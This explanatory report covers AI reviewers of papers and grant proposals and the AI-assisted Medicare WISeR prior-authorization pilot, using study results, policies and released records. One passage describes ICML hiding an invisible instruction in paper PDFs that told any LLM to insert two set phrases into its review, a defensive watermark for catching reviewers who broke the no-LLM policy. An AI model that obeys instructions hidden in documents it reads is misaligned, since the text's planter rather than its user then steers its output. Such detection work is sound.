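The most detailed evidence on written criticism comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged, in order, whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated humans.

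This comparison is demanding because it sets the AI against the best of up to three human reviewers, but it also favours the AI in one way. The models were told to give no more than five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. A person who adds small corrections to three important points will have a lower percentage than a model that gives only the important points. On the project's companion page, CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) also compares whole reviews. By that measure, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, Claude on 32.1% and Gemini on 30.3%.

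*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports an even more favourable result. The study used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 rated Claude's reviews above the experts' on every criterion. Claude's reviews had about a third of the experts' rate of incorrect claims and no invented sources. Former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in a blind comparison of a sample.

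King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Differences in the models, the journals or the standard of the human reviewers may explain the conflict.

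None of this shows that an AI reviewer can decide which papers to accept, because a reviewer can give excellent advice on a paper and still misjudge whether it is better than another. The Harvard service tells its reviewers to help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. All 82 papers in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues had already been published, so the study did not test whether an AI reviewer would keep a bad paper from being published.

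### Can AI scores pick the right papers?

Baumann and colleagues tested AI scores in a simulation and on real reviews. In the simulation, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT's scores averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude's 6.1, against 4.3 from human reviewers. A conference with a fixed number of places could correct for higher scores by raising its pass mark. Differences in how AI and human reviewers rank papers are harder to correct. The AI scores correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

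Human reviewers don't agree closely either. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, the correlation between two human readings of the same ICLR paper is between 0.19 and 0.27, so 0.15 is closer to the human level than it looks. The figure of 0.49 is more worrying, because it means the AI reviewers share a view of the papers that human reviewers mostly do not.

The AI reviews were also similar in wording. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.470 for humans, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase of that kind appeared in human reviews of even 1% of the papers. The difference in similarity was much smaller among real ICLR reviews, at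 0.486 for those flagged as fully AI-written and 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers use various models and prompts, and some reviews in the comparison group had AI help, so the simulation probably exaggerates how uniform real AI reviewing would be.

For the real reviews, Baumann and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well scores predicted acceptance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Across 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI-written review, the AUC was 0.822 for the average score in the human reviews and 0.710 for the average score in the AI-written ones.

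The gap between 0.822 and 0.710 is weak evidence of how well a model would rank papers on its own, because area chairs saw the human scores before making the decisions those scores are supposed to predict. They also saw the scores in the AI-written reviews, but most papers had more human reviews, which gave the human average more influence and made it less noisy. Some reviewers may also have picked a score themselves and asked a model to write the justification, and a detector can't distinguish those reviews from ones where the model chose the score.

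Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested newer models more directly in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each score 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics. Of these papers, 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters, and 100 chosen for oral presentation, which ICLR reserves for a small minority of papers.

| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
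|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none distinguished oral papers from posters. The models never gave a 0 or a 10, although human reviewers gave both. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because their figures average several people's scores and those scores helped determine each paper's category.

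The models, too, may have had an advantage in telling accepted papers from rejected ones. Alharbi points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper was revised after review, while the public copy of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read. A study that uses public copies therefore partly tests whether a model can recognise a paper that has been improved.

Telling two groups apart on average is also much easier than deciding individual cases. If a conference accepts 30% of its papers, a program that rejects everything will be right 70% of the time. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared several AI methods with this rule on ICLR papers. Only one method predicted the decisions more accurately than the rule, by 0.3 percentage points. The best method's agreement with the decisions was 0.112, on a scale where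 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, agreement between the two committees at NeurIPS 2021 was about 0.34.

A larger panel does better. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different companies review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. So AI scores do help predict what people will think of a paper, at least when they are averaged across several models.

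That panel became less useful when its models read one another's reviews, because their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 5.8% of submissions when they read human reviews, and on 11.2% when they read AI reviews. Some of this difference is expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on the human reviews.

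Scores from newer models are also noisy. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model tested, GPT-6-Sol, is newer than the models in the Baumann and Camelo-Guerrero studies, but it gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, and a conference could reduce the noise by averaging several runs. But if a paper gets a single AI review and scores near the pass mark, it may still be accepted or rejected by luck.

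### Undeclared AI reviewing

Many conferences already receive AI reviews they did not ask for. Pangram Labs flagged 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-written, which is the 21% mentioned earlier. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, so the offence was concealment. Outside computer science, the peer review newsletter Scalene reports that nearly 40% of reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* now contain some AI-generated text.

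These figures depend on software that classifies writing style. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written if an LLM had polished the prose. At a large conference, even a low error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a different method in 2026. It assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work. No reviewer who had asked for the permissive policy was placed under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked for violations. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases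 in its review. Software picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. A person checked every match. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001.

The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these people, who had to review because they had submitted papers. The rejections had nothing to do with the papers' quality, and some will have hurt co-authors who had broken no rule.

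The watermark could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer. News of it spread early in the review period, and models did not always follow the hidden instruction. Much more use went undetected. Kim, Deng and colleagues later ran an anonymous survey, in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it prohibited. Some of this use may have been minor, but reviewers who broke the rules had a reason not to respond.

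The same researchers ran a randomized experiment on the two policies and found almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. These results are somewhat reassuring about letting reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish prose. But neither policy allowed AI to judge papers, and the experiment compared rules rather than what reviewers actually did, so it does not show that AI judgments are harmless. Baumann and colleagues describe a closer test designed by NeurIPS 2026. It randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and had area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

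### What does each kind of reviewer catch?

AI reviewers are most useful for checks that take patience, such as testing calculations, reading the submitted code, following up references and comparing numbers across a long paper. Human reviewers often lack the time for these checks. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, about a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. Among committee members at AAAI, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed.

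Slightly more of them, 49.4%, agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Wei and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. The combined reviews of all eight models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Their measure gave the models no credit for problems that only an AI had noticed, so it shows only what a conference would lose without human reviewers.

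AI and human reviewers also stress different weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that LLMs more often pointed out missing comparisons with existing methods, while people more often asked how much computing a method needs. Teo and colleagues found that their system focused on whether claims were valid, while human reviewers paid more attention to novelty and clear writing. Human specialists also know their subfield's conventions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues traced most of the AI's incorrect criticisms to a lack of knowledge of such conventions, losing track of material in long papers, and treating minor issues as serious.

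*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) may explain that last fault. It found that recent models draw many of their criticisms from the appendix and treat the whole paper as one unit, while people give the main text more weight. Some of those criticisms identify real problems, but a model that gives a missing detail in the appendix as much weight as a flaw in the main argument will have trouble judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Poor judgment of these was the most common complaint in respondents' written comments on the AAAI reviews.

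AI reviewers are more useful to a journal that publishes all sound work than to a conference that accepts only the best quarter of its submissions. The journal mainly needs reviewers to find errors, and AI can already find a useful share of them. The conference has to choose between papers with no obvious errors, which is where AI judgment is weakest.

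## What happens when AI screens grant applications?

Like a selective conference, a funder has to choose between submissions that may all be sound, but it also has to judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) point out that grant reviewers must assess value for money and the feasibility of a multi-year plan, which reviewers of finished papers do not. Two funders have nevertheless let AI do the first round of screening, and only one of them had people check the AI's rejections.

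### The CRANE call

CRANE is a British network of cybersecurity researchers. Its money comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the councils that make up UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and it passes some of this on in small grants. In June 2026 CRANE (2026) published a call for pilot projects, with about £580,000 to give out and a limit of £50,000 per project. The call document made these statements about AI:

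- Applicants could use AI tools to write their proposals but remained responsible for the content.
- CRANE "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals".
- Reviewers would be accountable within CRANE for their reviews.
- Members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions.
- Any use of AI would be consistent with CRANE's duty to keep proposals confidential.

The call closed on 31 July, and CRANE expected to tell applicants the outcome by 11 September. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed that the network had used AI to reject half of the proposals before any person had read them. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, a project web page on AI scoring, lists a *Science* article on the story, whose headline described researchers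 as "dismayed", and a *Research Professional* article in which the funder defended its data security. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had agreed to review every application again, including those that had passed the AI screening.

In its call document, CRANE described a process in which reviewers assess the proposals, and the panel then ranks them and identifies any that are not fundable. It did not name a tool, set out a way to appeal, or say that AI could reject an application on its own. Applicants could reasonably have expected AI to advise reviewers or sort the queue, but for half of them AI decided alone. CRANE could argue that it kept to the letter of its call, since the panel could still rank the remaining proposals. In the same document, CRANE suggested research on how to avoid automation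 bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, gives out €145 million a year for research, according to Science|Business. It uses AI to screen applications to a biomedical programme, but no application fails on the AI's word alone. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, describe the process:

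1. The AI scores every application and flags the lowest.
2. Two human experts quickly review each flagged application.
3. If the AI and both experts think an application is weak, the foundation rejects it.
4. All the others go to full review, with detailed reports from three experts.

*When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round, the AI flagged 122 of 714 applications, or 17%. Human reviewers reinstated 46 of the 122, and the foundation rejected the other 76. That left 638 for full review, and 34 of those won funding.

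So people overruled 38% of the AI's flags. The AI may still have been right about some of those 46 applications, because an application can deserve a full review and still have little chance of winning. Counting how many of the 46 were among the 34 winners would be a better check on the AI.

The foundation says it aims to remove "proposals that have no chance of being finally selected". Because so few applications win, even random removal would come close to meeting that aim. About 5% of the applications that reached full review won funding, so 76 picked at random from that group would have included only about four winners. The screening probably did better than that, but losing few winners would not by itself show that the AI judges applications well.

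The savings were modest too. Rejecting 76 applications early avoided 228 detailed reviews out of a possible 2,142, but the foundation needed 244 quick reviews to do it. If a quick review takes a quarter of the time of a detailed one, the net saving is about 8% of the reviewing work.

### What does a model learn from past winners?

The foundation's system combines three algorithms trained on successful past applications to favour those with a higher chance of funding. It therefore predicts what earlier panels would have chosen, which may not turn out to be good science. It may detect real weaknesses, such as a vague plan, but it may also favour anything else that past winners happened to share, such as a fashionable topic, a familiar method or the polished prose of a university with a good grants office. An unusual idea could score badly because few past winners resemble it.

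Past decisions can also be unfair. Sandström and Thelwall used a famous example, the 1994 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that women needed a substantially stronger publication record than men to get the same scores from the council's reviewers. A model trained on the council's winners could have learned to favour any feature of the text that was more common in men's applications, even with the names removed.

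Such a model's errors are hard to correct through retraining. If it rejects a type of application every year, no application of that type will win, and the next set of training data will seem to confirm its decisions. This is the missing evidence that Hedden and Raghavan worry about. The human reviewers at "la Caixa" weaken this loop by returning some flagged applications to the competition. The model also can't explain its decisions, as Science|Business points out, while a human reader can at least give a reason. Even with these safeguards, the foundation's evaluators were sceptical.

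### How closely do AI scores match expert scores?

In September 2026, the month of the CRANE rejections, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) released *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, the first study of how well LLMs score recent applications for general research grants. They obtained 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023, two run by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), another part of UKRI. They also had scores from two groups of experts. Reviewers had scored applications from 1 to 6. Members of the funding panels had then read the reviews of the shortlisted applications and scored those applications from 0 to 10 before meeting to discuss them.

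Of the six open-weight models that Thelwall and colleagues tested, Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 27B performed best. They had it score each application ten times with differently worded prompts, then averaged the results. Averaging matters because the model gives most applications nearly the same score. In the second ESRC call, its averages had a mean of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 4.09 and 0.83 for the reviewers. A funder could use such scores to rank applications, but could not take them at face value.

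The study therefore measured rank correlation, which compares the order of the applications and ignores the size of the scores.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Another expert of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| With the average of the reviewers | 0.26 | – |
| With an individual reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| With the average of the panel members | 0.17 | – |
| With an individual panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model did slightly worse than one more reviewer would have, on the like-for-like comparison of 0.19 with the 0.24 between two reviewers. The 0.26 isn't directly comparable with that 0.24, because an average is less noisy and so easier to predict. The model did much worse than one more panel member, although panel members had all read the same reviews, which probably brought their scores closer together. When comparing two applications, Gemma's ranking matched the reviewers' 57% to 61% of the time,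 depending on the call, compared with 50% by chance.

The model received only two sections of each application, on the project's vision and approach, while the reviewers also had information about the team, budget and ethics. The model might have done better with the whole application.

Evidence from the Swedish fellowships suggests that more text may not help. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal details from 142 of the 1994 applications and had six open-weight models score them. The models' rankings correlated 0.22 on average with the experts' rankings. Gemma 3 27B again did best, reaching 0.33 when it read only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it read the full text. The sample is too small to show that the full text made things worse, but it did not clearly help any of the models. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluations in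 any meaningful sense. A guess from the summary can still be useful for sorting, but an applicant with an ordinary summary and an excellent research plan would get little credit for the plan.

The models also agreed with each other more than with the experts (0.34 versus 0.22), as AI reviewers of conference papers do. Averaging several models raised the correlation with experts only slightly.

Both studies used small and mid-sized models that a funder can run on its own computers. The best commercial models might do better, but it's hard to predict by how much. In the British study, the smallest version of Gemma was clearly worse than the largest, but two models designed to reason step by step were also worse than Gemma. Thelwall and colleagues also cite a study of applications to use a physics facility, where correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and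 the tool. A funder can't assume a result from one programme will hold in another.

### How many good applications would a cut lose?

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and rejects the half with the lowest AI scores. If those scores correlate 0.26 with the human reviewers' average scores, how many of the reviewers' top 100 applications would the funder reject?

Let *X* be the reviewers' average and *Y* the AI score, and assume that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

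*Y* = 0.26*X* + 0.966*Z*

where *Z* is variation unrelated to the reviewers' opinion, on the same scale. The number 0.966 is √(1 − 0.26²), which keeps the standard deviation of *Y* at 1.

1. The top tenth on *X* starts at 1.28. The average within it is 1.755, which is the height of the normal curve at 1.28 (0.1755) divided by 0.1.
2. An application at that average has an expected AI score of 0.26 × 1.755 = 0.456.
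3. The funder rejects it if *Y* is below 0, which happens when *Z* is below −0.456/0.966 = −0.47.
4. The probability of that is 32%.

The funder would lose about 32 of the reviewers' top 100, compared with 50 if it had rejected half the applications at random. (Using the single average for the whole top tenth, and treating a rank correlation as an ordinary one, each change the answer by about one point or less.) The loss falls quickly if the cut is smaller:

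| Share of applications rejected | Top 100 lost with AI scores | Top 100 lost at random |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 4 | 10 |
| Lowest 25% | 12 | 25 |
| Lowest 50% | 32 | 50 |

A single human reader would also lose good applications. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, one reviewer's score should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others, since 0.24/√[(1 + 2 × 0.24)/3] = 0.34. By the same steps, a funder that rejected half the applications on one person's reading would lose 26 of the top 100. Using AI instead would lose six more, so most of the losses come from rejecting half the applications on a single opinion.

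These figures treat the reviewers' average as correct, but the reviewers agree so little that some of the top 100 are there by luck. They also aren't an estimate for CRANE, whose tool may have been more or less accurate than Gemma. But CRANE rejected half of its applications, while "la Caixa" rejected 11%. With equally good AI scores, CRANE's cut would lose far more strong applications, even if "la Caixa" had no human reviewers.

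### Can AI find the flaws in a proposal?

A low correlation with human scores might be acceptable if AI caught serious faults that people miss. Thorne and colleagues tested this by adding faults to six recent EPSRC applications from a computer science department. They devised 42 changes, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff, compressing the timetable or deleting the explanation of acronyms. Some changes altered the funder's call instead, so that the proposal no longer fitted it.

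GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, then reviewed the damaged versions in three ways. In the first, it read the whole proposal at once. In the second, it read the proposal in groups of related sections. In the third, it played a "council" of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, whose reviews a chair combined. Three other models judged whether each review had criticised the damage. The table gives the share of cases in which the review clearly did so.

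| Type of damage | Whole proposal | Section by section | Council of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Competency of the team | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

The overall detection rate was 21.2%, with partial matches counted as half. None of the systems ever noticed unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suggest that the model works out what an unclear passage probably means instead of flagging it. That helps someone who wants a summary, but a human reviewer may not be able to work out the meaning. Lack of clarity was among the most common complaints of the experienced EPSRC reviewers in the study.

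The council of personas used far more computing than a single reading and detected no more. Its scores were also unreliable. When the model scored the same proposals repeatedly, only 11% of the variation in the council's scores reflected differences between proposals, and the rest was noise. The share was 14% when the model read the whole proposal at once and 50% when it read section by section. A funder that used the council or the whole-proposal reading for triage would reject applications largely by chance unless it averaged many runs.

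No people reviewed the damaged proposals, so the test does not show that human reviewers would have found more. It also used only six proposals, all from one university, and a larger model would probably catch more of the damage. Still, the uneven results are a reason for caution about using AI for triage. The model was best at detecting a mismatch with the call, which an administrator can check, and poor at detecting that a team had lost people it needed. On the undamaged proposals, its comments also dwelt on compliance matters such as data protection, which experienced reviewers seldom thought worth raising.

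### What do funders allow?

Most funders' rules on AI govern what reviewers may do, and their main concern has been confidentiality, because an unfunded proposal contains ideas that competitors could use. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred reviewers from using generative AI in 2023. In its notice, quoted by Library Learning Space, the NIH expressed concern about "where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used in the future". The Australian Research Council introduced a ban that July after learning of reviews that ChatGPT appeared to have written. According to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, the European Research Council had not yet discussed the matter, and the US National Science Foundation had set up a working group.

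Thorne and colleagues report that UKRI lets applicants use generative AI to brainstorm, structure and edit their proposals but bars reviewers from using it at all. CRANE promised to follow norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice" but still used AI to reject proposals. A rule against reviewers pasting proposals into a chatbot does not settle whether a funder may use its own model for triage.

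Confidentiality also affects accuracy. UKRI let Thelwall and colleagues use its data only in a secure system cut off from the internet, which ruled out the leading commercial models. A funder that keeps to the same standard is limited to models it can run itself, which are usually weaker. Using a stronger model means trusting an outside company with the proposals.

In September 2026, UKRI announced changes to grant assessment that include limits on demand, distributed peer review (in which applicants review one another's proposals), and tests of initial triage and desk rejection (turning down an application without full review). People can do both triage and desk rejection without AI, and whether a person or a machine does them will matter more than whether the process is called "triage".

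### The case for triage

UKRI has good reason to want a faster process. Grove, in *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*, reports that it receives 16,000 applications a year and takes a median of 195 days to decide. It aims to cut this to 90. According to Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set its target. Reviewers are also hard to find, and Sandström and Thelwall cite a private communication that researchers turn down nine in ten of UKRI's review requests. Most of the reviews they do write are for applications that will fail.

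The reviews are also a weak guide to quality. The correlation of 0.24 between UKRI reviewers is typical. Thelwall and colleagues cite 0.2 from an earlier study of 4,000 social science proposals. They also cite evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals in their own specialism, so an applicant whose reviewers know little about the subject has an advantage. Some funders have responded by drawing lots among applications that pass a quality threshold. An AI score that picks the better of two applications 57% to 61% of the time would do better than a lottery on average. But the same model is likely to reject the same application again next year, whereas a lottery would give the applicant a fresh chance.

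In *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs reports a more favourable result from evaluating its own process. The funder receives just over 70 letters of interest a year, which generalist reviewers cut to a shortlist of about 15. It found that AI could support decisions on par with those of human reviewers at a tenth of the cost. The pool was small and the documents were short, and matching human reviewers is a modest standard if they agree with each other as little as UKRI's do. But a funder that would otherwise rely on one hurried reader might lose little by using AI.

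Thelwall and colleagues think AI might even decide alone in exceptional cases, such as emergency funding or grants so small that expert review would cost too much relative to the award. CRANE's grants, some only £10,000, come close to that description. But CRANE limited even its largest proposals to 4,000 words, which a person can read in about 20 minutes, so a quick human check of the rejected half would have cost little.

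For larger grants, the evidence supports using AI to pick out a small group of the weakest applications for people to check. This saved little work at "la Caixa". A funder could save much more only by rejecting a larger share of applications or dropping the human check, and either change would make it lose more good applications. Triage also doesn't give a funder more money, so one that can fund only one application in five will still reject the other four. Salmon names this shortage of money as one cause of the pressure on applicants.

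## What has automated review of insurance and benefit claims shown?

Unlike a research funder, an insurer checks each claim against a fixed standard and can approve every valid one. Software should be better suited to this than to judging the promise of a research plan, but an insurer also saves money when it refuses a claim.

The fullest public record of such a system comes from Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or have disabilities. Private insurers routinely require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, but traditional Medicare seldom did. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private technology companies review the pilot's prior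 authorization requests with the help of AI.

### How does a request get decided?

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A doctor's office sends a request and the patient's records to the company responsible for that state, either directly or through Medicare's regional claims contractor.
2. The company checks the paperwork. If the treatment falls outside the pilot or the patient's details are invalid, the company dismisses the request without considering medical need.
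3. The company compares the records with Medicare's published coverage criteria for the treatment.
4. It approves or refuses the request, normally within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The doctor can also give the treatment anyway and appeal when Medicare denies the bill.

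A doctor may skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill after the treatment and before Medicare pays. The doctor risks not getting paid.

Software can help at the second, third and fourth stages. *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a set of slides for Ohio doctors from Innovaccer, the company handling that state, describes tuning AI to find specific information in patients' charts and looking for better tools to read scanned text. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software may approve a request on its own but can only recommend a refusal, which a clinician with relevant expertise must review. This arrangement guards against wrongful refusals but accepts some wrongful approvals, the reverse of a drug regulator's priorities.

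Under the guide, companies can also refuse requests that contain technical errors or too little documentation, so a count of refusals includes some made over paperwork and others based on medical judgment.

### Who does the reviewing, and what do they review?

The pilot covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, fusion of the neck vertebrae, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that already had published coverage criteria and that patients do not usually need in an emergency. It postponed two others, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

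About 207,500 people in the six pilot states received at least one of the services selected for review in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of national spending on these services, mostly because their price had risen sharply. CMS cut that price nationwide on the day the pilot began, so a fall in total spending will not by itself show that the reviews work.

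Each state has one company. The table combines CMS's list with problems CMS raised in letters to four of them between January and March 2026.

| State | Company | Problem raised by CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working a month after its due date |
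| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of denial |

### How do the companies get paid?

CMS pays a company for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. For each refused request, the payment is

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

where *B* is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient has the treatment, *d* is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors already denied as medically unnecessary before the pilot, and *q* depends on the company's quality score. The term *d* removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. The company then gets a quarter of the rest, which CMS calls averted spending.

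Suppose a treatment typically costs Medicare $1,000 and contractors used to deny 3% of claims for it. A company with a quality score of 85% or more then earns $970 × 0.25, or $242.50, for each refusal. A score between 60% and 84% sets *q* at 0.95 and reduces the payment to $230. A score below 60%, however low, sets *q* at 0.90 and reduces the payment to $218, so the company could make up the lost income by refusing 11% more requests. CMS may also pay half of the expected total in advance, without adjusting it for quality until the accounts are settled.

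CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that other rules discourage wrong refusals. A company gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, and it pays for reviewing each resubmission. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments, demand a correction plan or expel a company from the pilot.

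These rules weaken the incentive but do not remove it. The company receives no payment for a reversed refusal, but it would also have received none for approving the request. If a company wrongly refuses 100 of the requests in the example and doctors get 60 of them reversed, it still earns $9,700 from the other 40, less the cost of handling the resubmissions. The quality score takes away at most a tenth of the payment, so the main deterrent is CMS's willingness to audit and punish.

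The pilot's planned exemption for reliable doctors creates a similar conflict. A doctor who submits at least 10 requests and gets 90% of them approved can stop asking for approval. The company decides which requests count towards the 90%, and it earns nothing from refusing a doctor's requests once that doctor is exempt.

### What do the released records show?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot and has published them in batches. The first batch, released in September, included a status report from 30 March. It showed that two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the pilot's first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. Another status report recorded a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

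The same batch contained a warning that Innovaccer gave CMS about a month before the AI review programme was due to start in Ohio. The company said its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested with doctors because there had not been time. It planned to approve every request automatically, without review, until the software was ready. It wrote that, since CMS would not delay the start, "auto-affirming is the only path available".

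In October EFF released CMS's warning letters. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes the letters and the companies' replies. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, which had joined a month after the others, said its problems "were technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process". CMS told Innovaccer to submit a corrective plan and threatened to withhold its payments. EFF reports that CMS also demanded a corrective plan from Virtix. The release does not include a written response from Innovaccer or Virtix.

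For patients, delay could matter as much as refusal. In an April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals, respondents reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey came from an industry group and was made public by a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot, so it may not be typical. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who had been driving to the city every quarter for a spinal injection. In February his clinic told him that he now needed approval first, and he had to come back about a month later, spending 10 hours on the road for one injection.

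### Model error, unready operations or payment incentives?

These problems could have three different causes, each of which would need a different remedy. Software may misread a chart or misapply a criterion. A company may lack the staff, working portal or data connections to issue decisions on time. Or a company may refuse too readily because refusals are profitable. Critics often treat the problems as evidence of the first cause, that AI makes bad medical decisions.

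Most of the documented failures suggest that operations weren't ready. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, although doctors and Innovaccer had warned that this was too soon. Problems such as missing decision letters and portals that won't open are unrelated to how well a model reads medical records. In Arizona, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, doctors with approved requests had their bills denied because Medicare's own system had not yet issued the tracking number that each bill needs. In March, Ohio doctors reported that patients were in pain after waiting weeks for Innovaccer, even though the company had planned to approve every request.

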